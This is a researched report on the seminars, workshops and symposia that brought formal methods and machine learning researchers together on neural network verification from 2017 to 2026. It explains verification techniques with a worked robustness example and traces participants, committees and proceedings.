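# Workshops joining formal methods and machine learning in neural network verification

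## Two research communities and the problem they share

Neural network verification means proving that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates it. A neural network is a function whose numerical parameters are learned from examples, so nobody writes its rule down. Tests cover only the inputs that are tried. For a network that steers aircraft away from collisions, engineers also want a guarantee about the untried inputs.

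Two research communities work on neural network verification. The formal methods community uses logic and automated reasoning to prove properties of software and hardware. The machine learning community designs and trains the networks, and often calls its work on this problem certified robustness. The two communities publish at different conferences. Since 2017, researchers have set up seminars, workshops, a symposium and a yearly competition to bring them together. If those meetings had a lasting effect, it should be visible in shared standards, joint papers, or hiring between the two communities.

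### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x0 and x1, and two outputs:

y0 = 2x0 − x1

y1 = x0 + x1

The network assigns an input to class 0 if y0 is the larger output and to class 1 if y1 is. At the point (0.5, 0.2), the outputs are 0.8 and 0.7, so the network assigns it to class 0. The property to verify is that y0 > y1 for every input within a distance ε of that point in each coordinate. Researchers call this property local robustness, meaning that a small change to the input must not change the class.

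Here the exact solution takes one line. Subtracting the outputs gives the margin, y0 − y1 = x0 − 2x1, which is 0.1 at the centre. The margin is smallest where x0 is lowest and x1 is highest, where it equals (0.5 − ε) − 2(0.2 + ε) = 0.1 − 3ε. For ε = 0.03 the minimum is 0.01, so the property holds at every point in the square. For ε = 0.05 the minimum is −0.05, so the property fails. The corner (0.45, 0.25) is a counterexample, with outputs 0.65 and 0.70. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) likewise reduce the question for image classifiers to the sign of the smallest margin over the region.

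A method that needs less computation bounds each output separately. At ε = 0.03, x0 lies between 0.47 and 0.53 and x1 between 0.17 and 0.23, so y0 is at least 2 × 0.47 − 0.23 = 0.71 and y1 is at most 0.53 + 0.23 = 0.76. These bounds allow y1 to exceed y0, so the method cannot decide the property, even though it is true. The bounds are too loose because y0 is lowest when x0 = 0.47 and y1 is highest when x0 = 0.53, and no single input has both values. Separate bounds prove the property only for ε below 0.02, although it is true up to one thirtieth, about 0.033.

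One remedy is to keep track of how the quantities depend on each other, as the subtraction above did. In *Formal Verification of Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) works through a slightly larger network. Plain intervals put its two outputs in [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap. Writing each quantity as a formula in the inputs narrows these ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which shows that the first output is always larger.

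Another remedy is to cut the input set into pieces. If we halve the square at x0 = 0.5, separate intervals prove the property on the right half, because y0 is at least 0.77 there and y1 is at most 0.76. We then keep halving any piece that remains unproven, in alternating directions. After five cuts in total, there are six pieces, each with its own interval proof. This method is called branch and bound, and many current tools are based on it.

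### Soundness, completeness and speed

A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never answers "true" for a false property, and complete if it always answers "true" or "false", given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. At ε = 0.03, a verifier using them has to answer "unknown". A program that tries ten thousand random points and answers "true" when it finds no violation is unsound, however often it is right.

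Both properties are desirable, but guaranteeing them together can take too much computation. Unlike the example above, real networks are not linear. Between their layers, most of the networks that verifiers handle apply a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so an exact method can treat the two cases separately, but n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every instance. Incomplete methods avoid the case analysis but fail to prove some properties that are true. Most of the technical work in both communities seeks better trade-offs between the computation required and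 the number of true properties left unproved.

Soundness proofs also apply only to a network computed with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In double-precision arithmetic with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour on particular hardware or software. These networks misled every verifier they tested. They presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, though soundness is a concept from formal methods.

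### How each community came to the problem

Formal methods researchers started with a given network and asked whether they could prove something about it. In 2010, CAV, one of their leading conferences, published a paper on this question by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella (cited in *Abstraction and Refinement*, 2022). According to Katz and colleagues, early tools of this kind handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

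Reluplex, the tool Katz and colleagues built, is a solver that takes a list of constraints describing the network, adds the statement that the property is false, and searches for numbers that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the property holds. The search extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair does not work. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, about ten times the size of any verified before. They proved, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

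The second formal methods route was abstract interpretation, an older technique for analysing programs. It passes a whole set of possible values through the program at once and ensures that the resulting set includes every value the program could produce. The interval calculation above is its simplest form. Urban credits a 2018 system called AI2 with first applying it to neural networks.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the machine learning community's interest in verification to a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that described adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies them. Researchers proposed defences, and other researchers broke them. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via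 the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, complained that attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to one ICLR conference before its review period ended, and they wanted a guarantee that would end this cycle.

Wong and Kolter judged the exact solvers too slow to run inside a training loop, where the worst case for each example has to be calculated thousands of times. They instead used an upper limit on the worst case that was quick to compute, and trained the network to reduce it, so that the network and its proof improved together. Their classifier of handwritten digits was guaranteed to have less than 5.8% error for any change of up to 0.1 per pixel.

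The formal methods tools took the network as fixed and looked for a stronger proof, whereas certified training keeps the weak proof and looks for a network on which it succeeds. In *CTBENCH* (2024), on the same digits and with the same limit of 0.1, a network trained against simulated attacks classified 98.97% of images correctly under attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. A network trained with plain interval bounds was certified on 98.26% of images. The first network may still be robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. Digits are also an easy case, and Kaulen and colleagues point out that networks trained for certification generally do far worse on unaltered data than ordinary ones. They also find it surprising that training with interval bounds, which are among the loosest available, currently produces the best certified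 networks.

Formal methods researchers could offer machine learning researchers exact methods and a vocabulary for guarantees, and in return could get fast bounds, graphics processors and control over training. Building a verifier by abstract interpretation requires expertise in formal methods, network architectures and efficient numerical programming, according to *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025), and few people have all three.

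The two communities exchanged some ideas through published papers, without workshops, and the workshops should be judged against that baseline. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that Rüdiger Ehlers had already used their method's ReLU approximation as a step inside an exact solver. Katz and colleagues took the idea of adversarial perturbations from machine learning and proved some of the ACAS Xu networks robust to them. Their paper appeared at CAV in July 2017, before any of the meetings in the table below.

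### Where the two communities publish

Both communities publish their finished work more in conferences than in journals. Formal methods papers go mainly to CAV and TACAS, and machine learning papers to ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. CAV now lists machine learning among the new domains it is expanding into, alongside its usual hardware and software. The two literatures have stayed separate enough that Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder (2025) could fill a survey, *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks*, with ten years of work from formal verification conferences alone. They chose that limit deliberately, so the survey is evidence that two bodies of work exist, but little evidence of whether researchers in each community read the other's papers.

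Some researchers are hard to place in one community. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich published AI2 at a security conference and its successors at both NeurIPS and POPL, a programming languages conference. Any count of papers that span the two communities depends on how one classifies such researchers.

Smaller meetings carry different weight in the two communities, mostly because of whether a paper can still be published elsewhere afterwards. With informal proceedings, an author can present a result and still publish it at a major conference. Formal proceedings give the author a citable publication but generally rule out a later one at the large machine learning conferences, which do not take work that has already appeared in an archival volume. ICML workshops are usually informal, so machine learning researchers use them to show work they will publish elsewhere, and a refereed workshop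 volume has little appeal for them. Formal methods researchers have more reason to want one. Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, which publishes CAV's papers, also publishes the proceedings of many smaller meetings, and a paper there is a modest but real publication.

The organisers seem to have felt this pull. The *Call for Papers* for the first FOMLAS workshop, in 2018, limited submissions to unpublished work and announced plans for a formal volume. A year later Katz (2019), in *CFP*, invited "presentation-only" papers that had recently appeared elsewhere, and promised informal proceedings. SAIV, the symposium that succeeded the workshop, has combined the two approaches. Giacobbe and Lukina (2026), in *Preface*, introduce a refereed Springer volume from a meeting that also accepted presentation-only papers. Not every meeting called a symposium plans a formal volume, and one held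 by AAAI, the artificial intelligence association, in 2019 planned only informal proceedings.

A count based on a SAIV volume will tend to understate how many machine learning researchers attended, because they had the most to gain by keeping their papers out of it.

### The venues from 2017 to 2026

Among the hosts, Schloss Dagstuhl is a German centre that holds week-long seminars by invitation. ETAPS is a group of European software conferences that hosted the first FoMLAS; CAV took over as host in 2019. ATVA is a smaller verification conference, and FLoC is an occasional joint meeting of logic and verification conferences, including CAV. WOLVERINE was a discussion workshop on open problems in learning and verification that merged with FoMLAS into SAIV in 2024. Sources number the SAIV meetings differently. SAIV's *2nd CfP* (2026) announced the ninth symposium, counting from the first FoMLAS,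 while *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls the same meeting the third.

| Date | Venue | Host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2017 | Seminar 17351, Machine Learning and Formal Methods | Schloss Dagstuhl |
| March 2018 | Seminar 18121, on machine learning and model checking | Schloss Dagstuhl |
| April 2018 | FoMLAS | ETAPS |
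| March 2019 | VNN19 | AAAI, at Stanford |
| 2019–2023 | FoMLAS, yearly | CAV |
| 2020–2026 | VNN-COMP, yearly | CAV and its workshops; SAIV from 2024 |
| October 2021 | WOLVERINE | ATVA |
| July 2022 | WFVML | ICML |
| August 2022 | WOLVERINE | FLoC |
| July 2023 | WFVML | ICML |
| July 2023 | WOLVERINE | CAV |
| July 2024 | SAIV | CAV |
| February 2025 | Seminar 25061, Logic and Neural Networks | Schloss Dagstuhl |
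| July 2025 | SAIV | CAV |
| July 2026 | SAIV | CAV, at FLoC |

Machine learning conferences hosted two of these meetings, both called WFVML. Most of the others took place alongside formal methods conferences, so machine learning researchers had to make a separate trip to attend.

### Three outcomes and what the records can show

Shared standards are the easiest outcome to observe. The main candidate is VNN-LIB, a common file format for stating the property to be verified. Its documentation and the competition rules show what the format can express and which tools must read it, but not whether people outside the competition use it. One community can also write a standard that the other ignores, so a standard counts as shared only if tools from both communities accept the same files.

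The author list of a joint paper shows that people collaborated, but not why. Two co-authors may have met at a workshop, or shared a supervisor ten years earlier. Dates help a little, because the workshops cannot have caused a collaboration that began before the first one was held. A later start is much weaker evidence that they did cause it, since interest in the subject grew quickly after 2017 and some joint papers would have appeared anyway.

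Hiring is the hardest of the three to trace. Personal pages and university announcements record that someone trained in one community took a post in the other, but they seldom include the reason. The numbers are small enough that a few well-known careers could suggest a trend that doesn't exist. Moves into companies may leave no public record.

Workshop programmes and committee lists are plentiful, but they are weak evidence that the two communities exchanged ideas. A programme records who spoke but not whether anyone listened, and some participants have complained that the dialogue was poor. A committee list shows who agreed to be listed and to review papers. Competition results are better evidence of effort, because a team has to make its tool run on other people's problems, but a team can do that without speaking to anyone from the other community.

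## Invited seminars and the 2019 Stanford symposium

For most meetings between the two communities, the surviving records list the organisers and speakers but not the audience. Invited seminars are the exception, because Schloss Dagstuhl publishes a list of participants for each of its seminars, and Japan's National Institute of Informatics does the same for the similar meetings it runs at Shonan, near Tokyo. Four of these seminars, in 2017, 2018, 2023 and 2025, were meant to bring formal methods researchers together with people from machine learning or artificial intelligence more broadly, and the lists show how far each one succeeded.

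### Dagstuhl in 2017 and 2018

Susmit Jha, Andreas Krause, Sanjit Seshia and Xiaojin Zhu organised the first seminar, Machine Learning and Formal Methods, in August 2017. Jha and Seshia work in formal methods, and Krause and Zhu work in machine learning. They thought the two communities had "rarely intersected" and saw four reasons why that was changing. Engineers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems, researchers were generating programs from examples, people in both fields had become interested in how a teacher can guide a learner, and learning was starting to help automated provers. Only the first reason concerns network verification. Adversarial analysis and repair, and deep learning with verification or synthesis, were the two of the nine session topics that came close to that subject.

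The organisers took unusual care to mix the two fields. They report in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* (2017) that they began with tutorials introducing each field to the other and tried to include speakers from both in every session. They also planned the seating at meals so that each table had about equal numbers from the two fields, and reshuffled it randomly each time. They counted about 40 participants, though the published list has 33 names. By a rough sorting, about a third of those 33 work mainly in machine learning, so balancing the tables was probably difficult.

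A seminar on floating-point programs was running at Dagstuhl in the same week, and the two groups held a joint panel on floating-point problems in machine learning programs. The topic proved relevant eight years later, when Szász and colleagues exploited rounding errors of this kind to attack verifiers.

The organisers reported that one participant had told them he started a new research project because of the seminar, and that a group was planning joint workshops at conferences of both communities, including CAV, ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS). Seshia, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning and Formal Methods (Dagstuhl Seminar 17351)*, add that the meeting "created new links between the two research communities". This is thin evidence. The organisers' summary identifies neither the participant nor the project, so a reader can't tell whether the work combined the two fields or involved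 neural networks. As for the workshops, FoMLAS began the following April, but the earliest ICML workshop in the table above dates from 2022.

The second seminar, in March 2018, paired machine learning with a narrower field, model checking, a formal methods technique that explores every state a system can reach in order to prove or refute a property. Three of the four organisers, Nils Jansen, Joost-Pieter Katoen and Jan Křetínský, worked on model checking. The fourth was Pushmeet Kohli of the AI company DeepMind. Before the meeting they posed nine research questions, including what verification could mean for a system whose model is incomplete and keeps changing, and whether the counterexamples a verifier finds could serve as training data. Four of the nine asked instead how machine learning could help verification.

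Most of the 41 people listed in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* (2018) came from verification groups. The machine learning minority, however, included several people working on neural network verification: Kohli, his colleagues Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Jonathan Uesato, and Rudy Bunel of Oxford. Rüdiger Ehlers, whose exact solver had used the same ReLU approximation as Wong and Kolter, also attended. The five-day seminar thus brought together researchers who had come to neural network verification from both fields. The organisers drew up a list of eight "great challenges" from the discussions, the first of which is the safety verification of deep neural networks.

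The organisers did not report any results at the time. Six years later, Jansen and Křetínský ran a successor with Jana Tumova and Mykel Kochenderfer, who co-wrote Reluplex. They wrote in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* (2024) that they were building on "various collaborations and results" from 2018, but gave no example. They also wrote that most of their invitees already published in several of the fields concerned. The divide may have narrowed by then, or the organisers may have known and invited the people who had crossed it.

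The successor moved from neural network verification to robotics, and none of its eight working groups was about verifying networks. Only four of its 37 participants had attended in 2018 (Jansen, Křetínský, Tumova and Sebastian Junges), and nobody from the DeepMind group came back.

### Shonan in 2023 and Dagstuhl in 2025

The Shonan meeting of October 2023, *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems* (Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker, 2023), was meant to bring together "key people from the FM and the AI communities", but nearly all of the 28 people on the invitation list work in formal methods or software engineering. The organisers planned tutorials to familiarise everyone with the terminology and methods of both fields, but none of the five was an introduction to machine learning. They covered the specification of AI systems, timing leaks, logical constraint solvers, AI ethics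 and automated driving.

Participants discussed safety rules for automated driving and ways to monitor or restrain a learning system while it runs. That focus is reasonable if you doubt that anyone will soon prove much about the network itself, and the organisers described verification techniques for learned components as "still quite limited". None of the talks presented a method for verifying neural networks, although the organisers cited Reluplex as a recent approach.

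One discussion group proposed more collaboration between formal methods experts and machine learning researchers, through a shared platform or a COST action (a European grant for research networks). Schloss Dagstuhl's first seminar had ended with much the same hope six years earlier, but this time hardly any machine learning researchers attended.

The Dagstuhl seminar of February 2025, Logic and Neural Networks, had a broader group. Vaishak Belle, Michael Benedikt, Dana Drachsler-Cohen and Daniel Neider invited people who use logic to verify neural networks, force them to obey constraints, supplement their training data, or explain their decisions. The 38 researchers who attended worked in fields that included formal verification, deep learning, theorem proving and databases, and they gave 19 talks.

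A few of these talks dealt with verification. Caterina Urban introduced abstract interpretation and related methods for networks, using an avionics example. Julien Girard-Satabin described seven years of applying the French Atomic Energy Commission's verification tools in industry. Gagandeep Singh argued that formal methods could improve large language models, drawing on a paper about certifying bias in them, then forthcoming at the machine learning conference ICLR.

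The organisers grouped participants by research area for the first round of discussions and mixed the areas in the second. According to *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), the verification group thought researchers in its own field were concentrating too much on "a very specific set of properties" whose practical value might not justify the effort. The group wanted its community to reach out to machine learning researchers and regulators, with specification languages that non-experts could use. A mixed group in the second round noted that research communities still had difficulty communicating with each other, and gave security researchers as an example.

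The organisers of this seminar expected five results, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Logic and Neural Networks* (2025), including "creating bridges" between researchers in computational logic and those in machine learning. Afterwards they listed three achievements: links among the participants, a set of open problems, and a more unified view of current approaches. They also hoped that the seminar would encourage new benchmarks, but they did not list bridges to machine learning among the achievements. They may only have been shortening the list, since links among the participants would include some machine learning researchers, but the omission fits what the verification group had said.

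The four attendance lists show little continuity. They contain 140 entries for 132 people, only six of whom attended more than one event. Seshia and Armando Solar-Lezama, who works on program synthesis, each attended three, and Erika Ábrahám, Ezio Bartocci, Luc De Raedt and Neider each attended two. Of the six, De Raedt comes closest to being a machine learning researcher, but his work combines logic with machine learning and so already lies between the two communities. The seminars gave many people one week of contact, and any lasting links they created must have continued elsewhere.

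### The 2018 summit in Oxford

Four months after the second Dagstuhl seminar, FLoC hosted a one-day Summit on Machine Learning Meets Formal Methods in Oxford, on 13 July 2018, with support from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Marta Kwiatkowska, an Oxford professor who works on verification, had advertised it in January. In her slides, *Looking to the future on… Logic and Learning* (2018), she associated logic with precision, guarantees and soundness, and deep learning with performance, "No guarantees!" and hidden assumptions, commenting, "Different cultures!" To show why the contrast mattered, she included an image of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel was changed.

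The speakers were more prominent than at any of the seminars. FLoC (2018) announced speakers including the logician Moshe Vardi, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Kohli, Vechev, representatives of Microsoft and NVIDIA, and Christian Szegedy of Google, whose paper had introduced adversarial examples. The final programme, FLoC's *SOMLMFM on Friday, July 13th* (2018), has twelve talks and a panel, covering machine ethics, theorem proving with deep networks, programs that write other programs from examples, explanations of automated decisions, the commercial use of AI, and whether machines more capable than people would remain beneficial.

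Only two of the twelve talks were directly about neural network verification. One was on AI2, the abstract interpretation system from Vechev's group. Kwiatkowska gave the other, *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees* (2018). Her method relies on Lipschitz continuity, meaning a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, so the output at one point restricts the outputs at all nearby points. As the algorithm evaluates more points, the upper and lower bounds on the output over the whole region move closer together. A user can stop it at any time and still have valid bounds.

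These two talks took up 50 minutes of five and a half hours. A third speaker reviewed adversarial examples and the opportunities for the two communities to work together, and another described how to combine verification with learning by trial and error. Even counting those, most of the day covered other subjects. The summit probably helped make the subject respectable among logicians, but its series of short lectures left little time for machine learning and formal methods researchers to discover a common problem.

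### VNN19

Unlike the summit, the Stanford symposium of 25–27 March 2019 devoted its entire programme to analysing neural networks. AAAI ran it as one of nine parallel symposia. The chairs were Clark Barrett of Stanford, a co-author of Reluplex, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, who also works on verification.

In the call that AAAI published, the chairs wrote that results were appearing in several research communities, naming formal verification, security and privacy, systems, and AI. They wanted to form a single "cross-cutting community" from these. Anyone could submit a paper. Work that had appeared elsewhere was welcome and got only a light review, which suited machine learning researchers. The call also listed collecting shared benchmarks among the symposium's objectives. The six other committee members came mostly from formal methods and automated reasoning, and none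 worked at a machine learning laboratory.

The programme, AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019), has 18 contributed talks and two invited ones. The chairs invited both speakers from outside formal methods. Suman Jana of Columbia University, who works on security and machine learning, spoke about training networks so that a verifier can prove them robust. Dvijotham, who had been at Dagstuhl the year before, spoke for DeepMind about the tightness and scalability of verification. Tightness is how close a calculated bound comes to the true worst case, and the separate bounds in the earlier worked example were not tight.

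On the second afternoon, three teams presented tools. Marabou, whose 13 authors included all five who wrote Reluplex, searches as Reluplex does for inputs that satisfy a set of constraints. Souradeep Dutta and colleagues presented Sherlock. RecurJac came from three machine learning researchers, Huan Zhang, Pengchuan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh. Unlike Marabou, it bounds a network's Jacobian matrix, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input.

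In the worked example, the margin x0 − 2x1 changes at a rate of 1 with x0 and −2 with x1, so moving each input by at most ε can lower it by at most 3ε. Here the rates alone give the exact answer. In a network with ReLUs, the rates vary across the input region, so RecurJac works through the layers to calculate limits on the rates that hold throughout the region. The resulting bound is sound but may be too loose to prove a true property.

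Barrett and Lomuscio wrote up the symposium for Baldini, Barrett and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series*, and noted that mixed integer linear programming kept coming up as an underlying technique. This is a standard way to solve linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then satisfies four constraints:

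y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

where a must be 0 or 1. If a is 0, the constraints force y to be 0, and if a is 1, they force y to equal x. An exact solver has to try both values of a for many ReLUs, and it usually has less to try when l and u are close together. Fast bounding methods such as Wong and Kolter's can supply those limits cheaply. At this point the work of the two communities fits together almost mechanically, and a researcher who has only seen one half of it has a practical reason to listen to the other.

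The chairs identified two more themes. One was robustness, which they valued partly because it gives researchers something to prove when nobody can specify what the network should do. No one has a formal definition of a picture of a cat, but it is easy to state that a tiny change to the picture should not alter its classification. This convenience may have led researchers to focus too much on robustness. The 2025 Dagstuhl group thought the field had concentrated too much on some properties, and local robustness may be among them.

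The other theme was closed-loop systems, in which a network controls a machine and the machine's new position becomes the network's next input. A proof about the network alone doesn't show that an aircraft avoids a collision, since that also depends on how the aircraft moves. Four talks addressed this problem, including one on Verisig, a tool by Radoslav Ivanov, Rajeev Alur and colleagues. Alur had attended the 2017 Dagstuhl seminar.

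By a rough count, five of the symposium's 20 talks came from people who publish mainly in machine learning or security, and the rest came from people in formal methods, control theory and automated reasoning. The programme lists every author of a paper, whether or not they travelled to Stanford, and there is no audience list to compare it with. Two of the talks were surveys, one by Changliu Liu and colleagues and one presented by Nina Narodytska. Many participants presumably needed a survey, since the papers they had to know were in conferences they did not usually read.

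On the last morning the participants spent an hour on benchmark formats. Until then each team had mostly tested its tool on its own choice of networks and properties, so it was hard to say which tool was better at what. Baldini and colleagues report that the discussion led to an effort to collect benchmarks and publish them in a standard format, modelled on SMT-LIB, a common language and library of test problems for the constraint solvers that formal methods researchers use. Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa and Barrett agreed to lead the effort, which led to VNN-LIB. Tacchella was a natural choice because he had co-authored the 2010 CAV paper that was among the first on the subject. But both leaders and SMT-LIB itself came from formal methods, so it was unclear whether machine learning researchers would use the result.

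### What each format made possible

An invited seminar can bring in people who would never have submitted a paper on the subject. Its organisers can give them a tutorial, seat them next to strangers at dinner and keep them for most of a week. The 2017 Dagstuhl organisers did all of this. An open symposium mostly attracts people who already care about the problem, and its chairs can't choose who submits. At VNN19, the chairs could correct the balance only through the invited talks and the panel.

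Self-selection helped when the participants had to agree on something practical. A file format is of little use unless tool developers adopt it, and at Stanford the developers of at least three tools had presented their work the afternoon before the discussion. In a seminar on everything that connects logic with learning, only a handful of participants would have had a tool to adapt, and the others would have had no reason to care about the format's details. The organisers of the 2025 seminar also wanted new benchmarks, but at the end they could report only that they hoped others would develop them.

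This comparison can't isolate the effect of format, because all four seminars were also much broader in subject than VNN19, which was almost entirely about neural network verification. A week at Dagstuhl with 30 developers of verification tools might have produced a standard just as quickly, and perhaps a better one, since they would have had more than an hour to discuss it.

The results also differ in how easy they are to check. Seminar organisers wrote their own summaries, usually soon after the event, and had good reason to be positive. Their claims of new links and a more unified view are almost impossible to disprove. Barrett and Lomuscio were also reporting on their own meeting, but they named two people and a task, so readers could check within a year or two whether the benchmarks existed.

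## Programmes, committees and proceedings of FoMLAS and SAIV

Three weeks after the Stanford symposium ended on 27 March 2019, Guy Katz, the lead author of Reluplex, invited papers for FoMLAS, a workshop at CAV in New York that July. He sent the call to a mailing list whose address begins with "vnn". At least four of the 14 people who chaired the workshop or reviewed its papers had chaired or spoken at the symposium. FoMLAS met every year until 2023, and SAIV replaced it in 2024. By 2026 the combined series had run for nine years, long enough for its committees, speakers and proceedings to show whether machine learning researchers came to play a larger part.

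### From FoMLAS to SAIV

The New York workshop was the second FoMLAS. ETAPS lists the first among its own workshops in Thessaloniki, on 20 April 2018, although Amir, Isac and colleagues (2023) write in *FoMLAS2023* that the workshop had accompanied CAV every year since 2018. Chih-Hong Cheng of fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, and Indranil Saha of IIT Kanpur, an Indian university, chaired the 2018 edition. Its call starts with self-driving cars and raises the questions of whether anyone can explain what a learned component is doing, predict what it will do next, and say who is to blame after an accident.

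All nine members of that first programme committee came from formal methods or control theory. Bartocci (2018), in *CALL FOR PARTICIPATION*, lists five invited speakers, of whom only A. Fawzi, presumably Alhussein Fawzi of DeepMind, worked in machine learning. Three of the people most active in neural network verification, Katz and DeepMind's Dvijotham and Kohli, were due to speak that same day in April 2018 at another workshop in a nearby room, Learning in Verification (LiVe). LiVe's official subject was how learning can speed up verification, whereas FoMLAS covered formal methods for learned systems. Křetínský organised LiVe and had also co-organised the Dagstuhl seminar that Dvijotham and Kohli attended the month before.

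Katz and Nina Narodytska of VMware Research took over as chairs in 2019 and moved FoMLAS to CAV. Only Cheng stayed on the committee from the 2018 team, so the 2019 workshop was close to a new one under an old name. Katz and Narodytska were still chairs in 2021, with Aws Albarghouthi, who works on programming languages, and in 2022 and 2023, with Katz's colleagues in Jerusalem. *4th Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS)*, by Albarghouthi, Katz and Narodytska, gives the same purpose as in 2019: to discuss how formal methods can make learned systems more predictable, explainable and accountable. Under that description, formal methods researchers provide the tools for solving machine learning researchers' problem.

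WOLVERINE, which met in 2021, 2022 and 2023, described a more equal relationship. Its *Workshop on Open Problems in Learning and Verification of Neural Networks* gave the challenge as "making machine learning and formal methods speak a common language". The organisers thought the hard part was stating what a network should do. A verifier needs a property in a formal language, while training uses statistics over a set of examples, and the organisers wanted specifications that could serve both. The 2022 edition had discussion tables and talks by leading researchers from both fields, and the organisers hoped participants would set up collaborations. The 2023 web page repeated the same text and named no collaborations from the earlier meetings, although a workshop's web page is an unlikely place to report them.

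SAIV's organisers presented it in 2024 as a continuation of both FoMLAS and WOLVERINE, but they number it from FoMLAS alone, which had met six times. This makes the 2026 meeting the ninth, and including WOLVERINE's three meetings would make it the twelfth. Springer, which publishes the proceedings, counts only the meetings that used the name SAIV, so its number for 2026 is the third. The title of the 2025 volume calls that year's meeting the second symposium, while the preface by Giacobbe and Lukina calls it the eighth. The first six meetings in the organisers' count have no SAIV volumes because they were FoMLAS workshops, and some of their papers appeared only in informal proceedings.

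The organisers' numbering fairly reflects who was involved. Of the 18 people who chaired FoMLAS 2022 or served on its committee, 16 were on the SAIV committee two years later.

The event itself changed little when FoMLAS became SAIV. It still lasts two days, as it had since 2022, and still takes place alongside CAV. The organisers changed the name, the scope, the size of the committee and the way they publish papers, though they had not settled how to publish when they started. In the call that Katz circulated in March 2024, less than four weeks before the submission deadline, they promised informal proceedings, with a formal volume afterwards only "if there is sufficient interest". On SAIV's submission page, apparently a later version of the same call, they promised publication in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, and the volume came out that year.

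### Papers and proceedings by edition

In the table below, a dash marks a figure missing from the organisers' calls, prefaces and web pages. The edition numbers are the organisers' own.

| Edition | Place | Submitted | Accepted | Proceedings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st, FoMLAS 2018 | Thessaloniki | – | – | Formal volume planned |
| 2nd, FoMLAS 2019 | New York | – | – | Informal |
| 3rd, FoMLAS 2020 | with CAV | – | – | – |
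| 4th, FoMLAS 2021 | with CAV | – | – | – |
| 5th, FoMLAS 2022 | Haifa | 17 | 17 | 8 papers, Springer |
| 6th, FoMLAS 2023 | Paris | – | 14 | 6 papers and a tutorial overview, EasyChair |
| 7th, SAIV 2024 | Montreal | – | – | 9 papers, Springer |
| 8th, SAIV 2025 | Zagreb | 28 | 13 | 13 papers and 4 from VNN-COMP, Springer |
| 9th, SAIV 2026 | Lisbon | 34 | 17 | 17 papers and 4 from VNN-COMP, Springer |

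The series became selective after 2022. That year, at least two committee members reviewed each submission, and the committee accepted them all (Isac, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022, *Software Verification and Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems*). In 2025, three members reviewed each paper, and SAIV accepted 46%. Of the 13 accepted papers, eight were regular papers, four were extended abstracts and one was a case study.

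Schweitzer Online's *AI Verification*, a bookseller's page describing the 2026 volume, lists 17 full papers and four competition contributions selected from 34 submissions. It is unclear whether the 34 include the competition papers. Excluding competition papers, the acceptance rate is 57% if they do and 50% if they don't. The 2026 call also invited short papers and benchmark studies, so some of the 17 may not be full-length research papers.

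Selectivity makes a Springer paper more valuable to a formal methods researcher, but not to a machine learning researcher who plans to submit the result to NeurIPS. The rise from eight papers in the 2022 volume to 17 in 2026 shows that interest grew, but much of that growth could therefore have come from formal methods researchers.

Seven of the eight papers in the 2022 volume had at least one author who chaired the workshop or sat on its committee. Corina Păsăreanu, who works on verification at Carnegie Mellon University and NASA, co-wrote three of them, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University co-wrote two. Such overlap is common at small workshops, where the committee often includes most researchers in the field. *1st International Symposium on AI Verification 2024* (Avni, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2024) lists nine papers, only four of which have an author from the committee,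 even though the committee had doubled in size since 2022.

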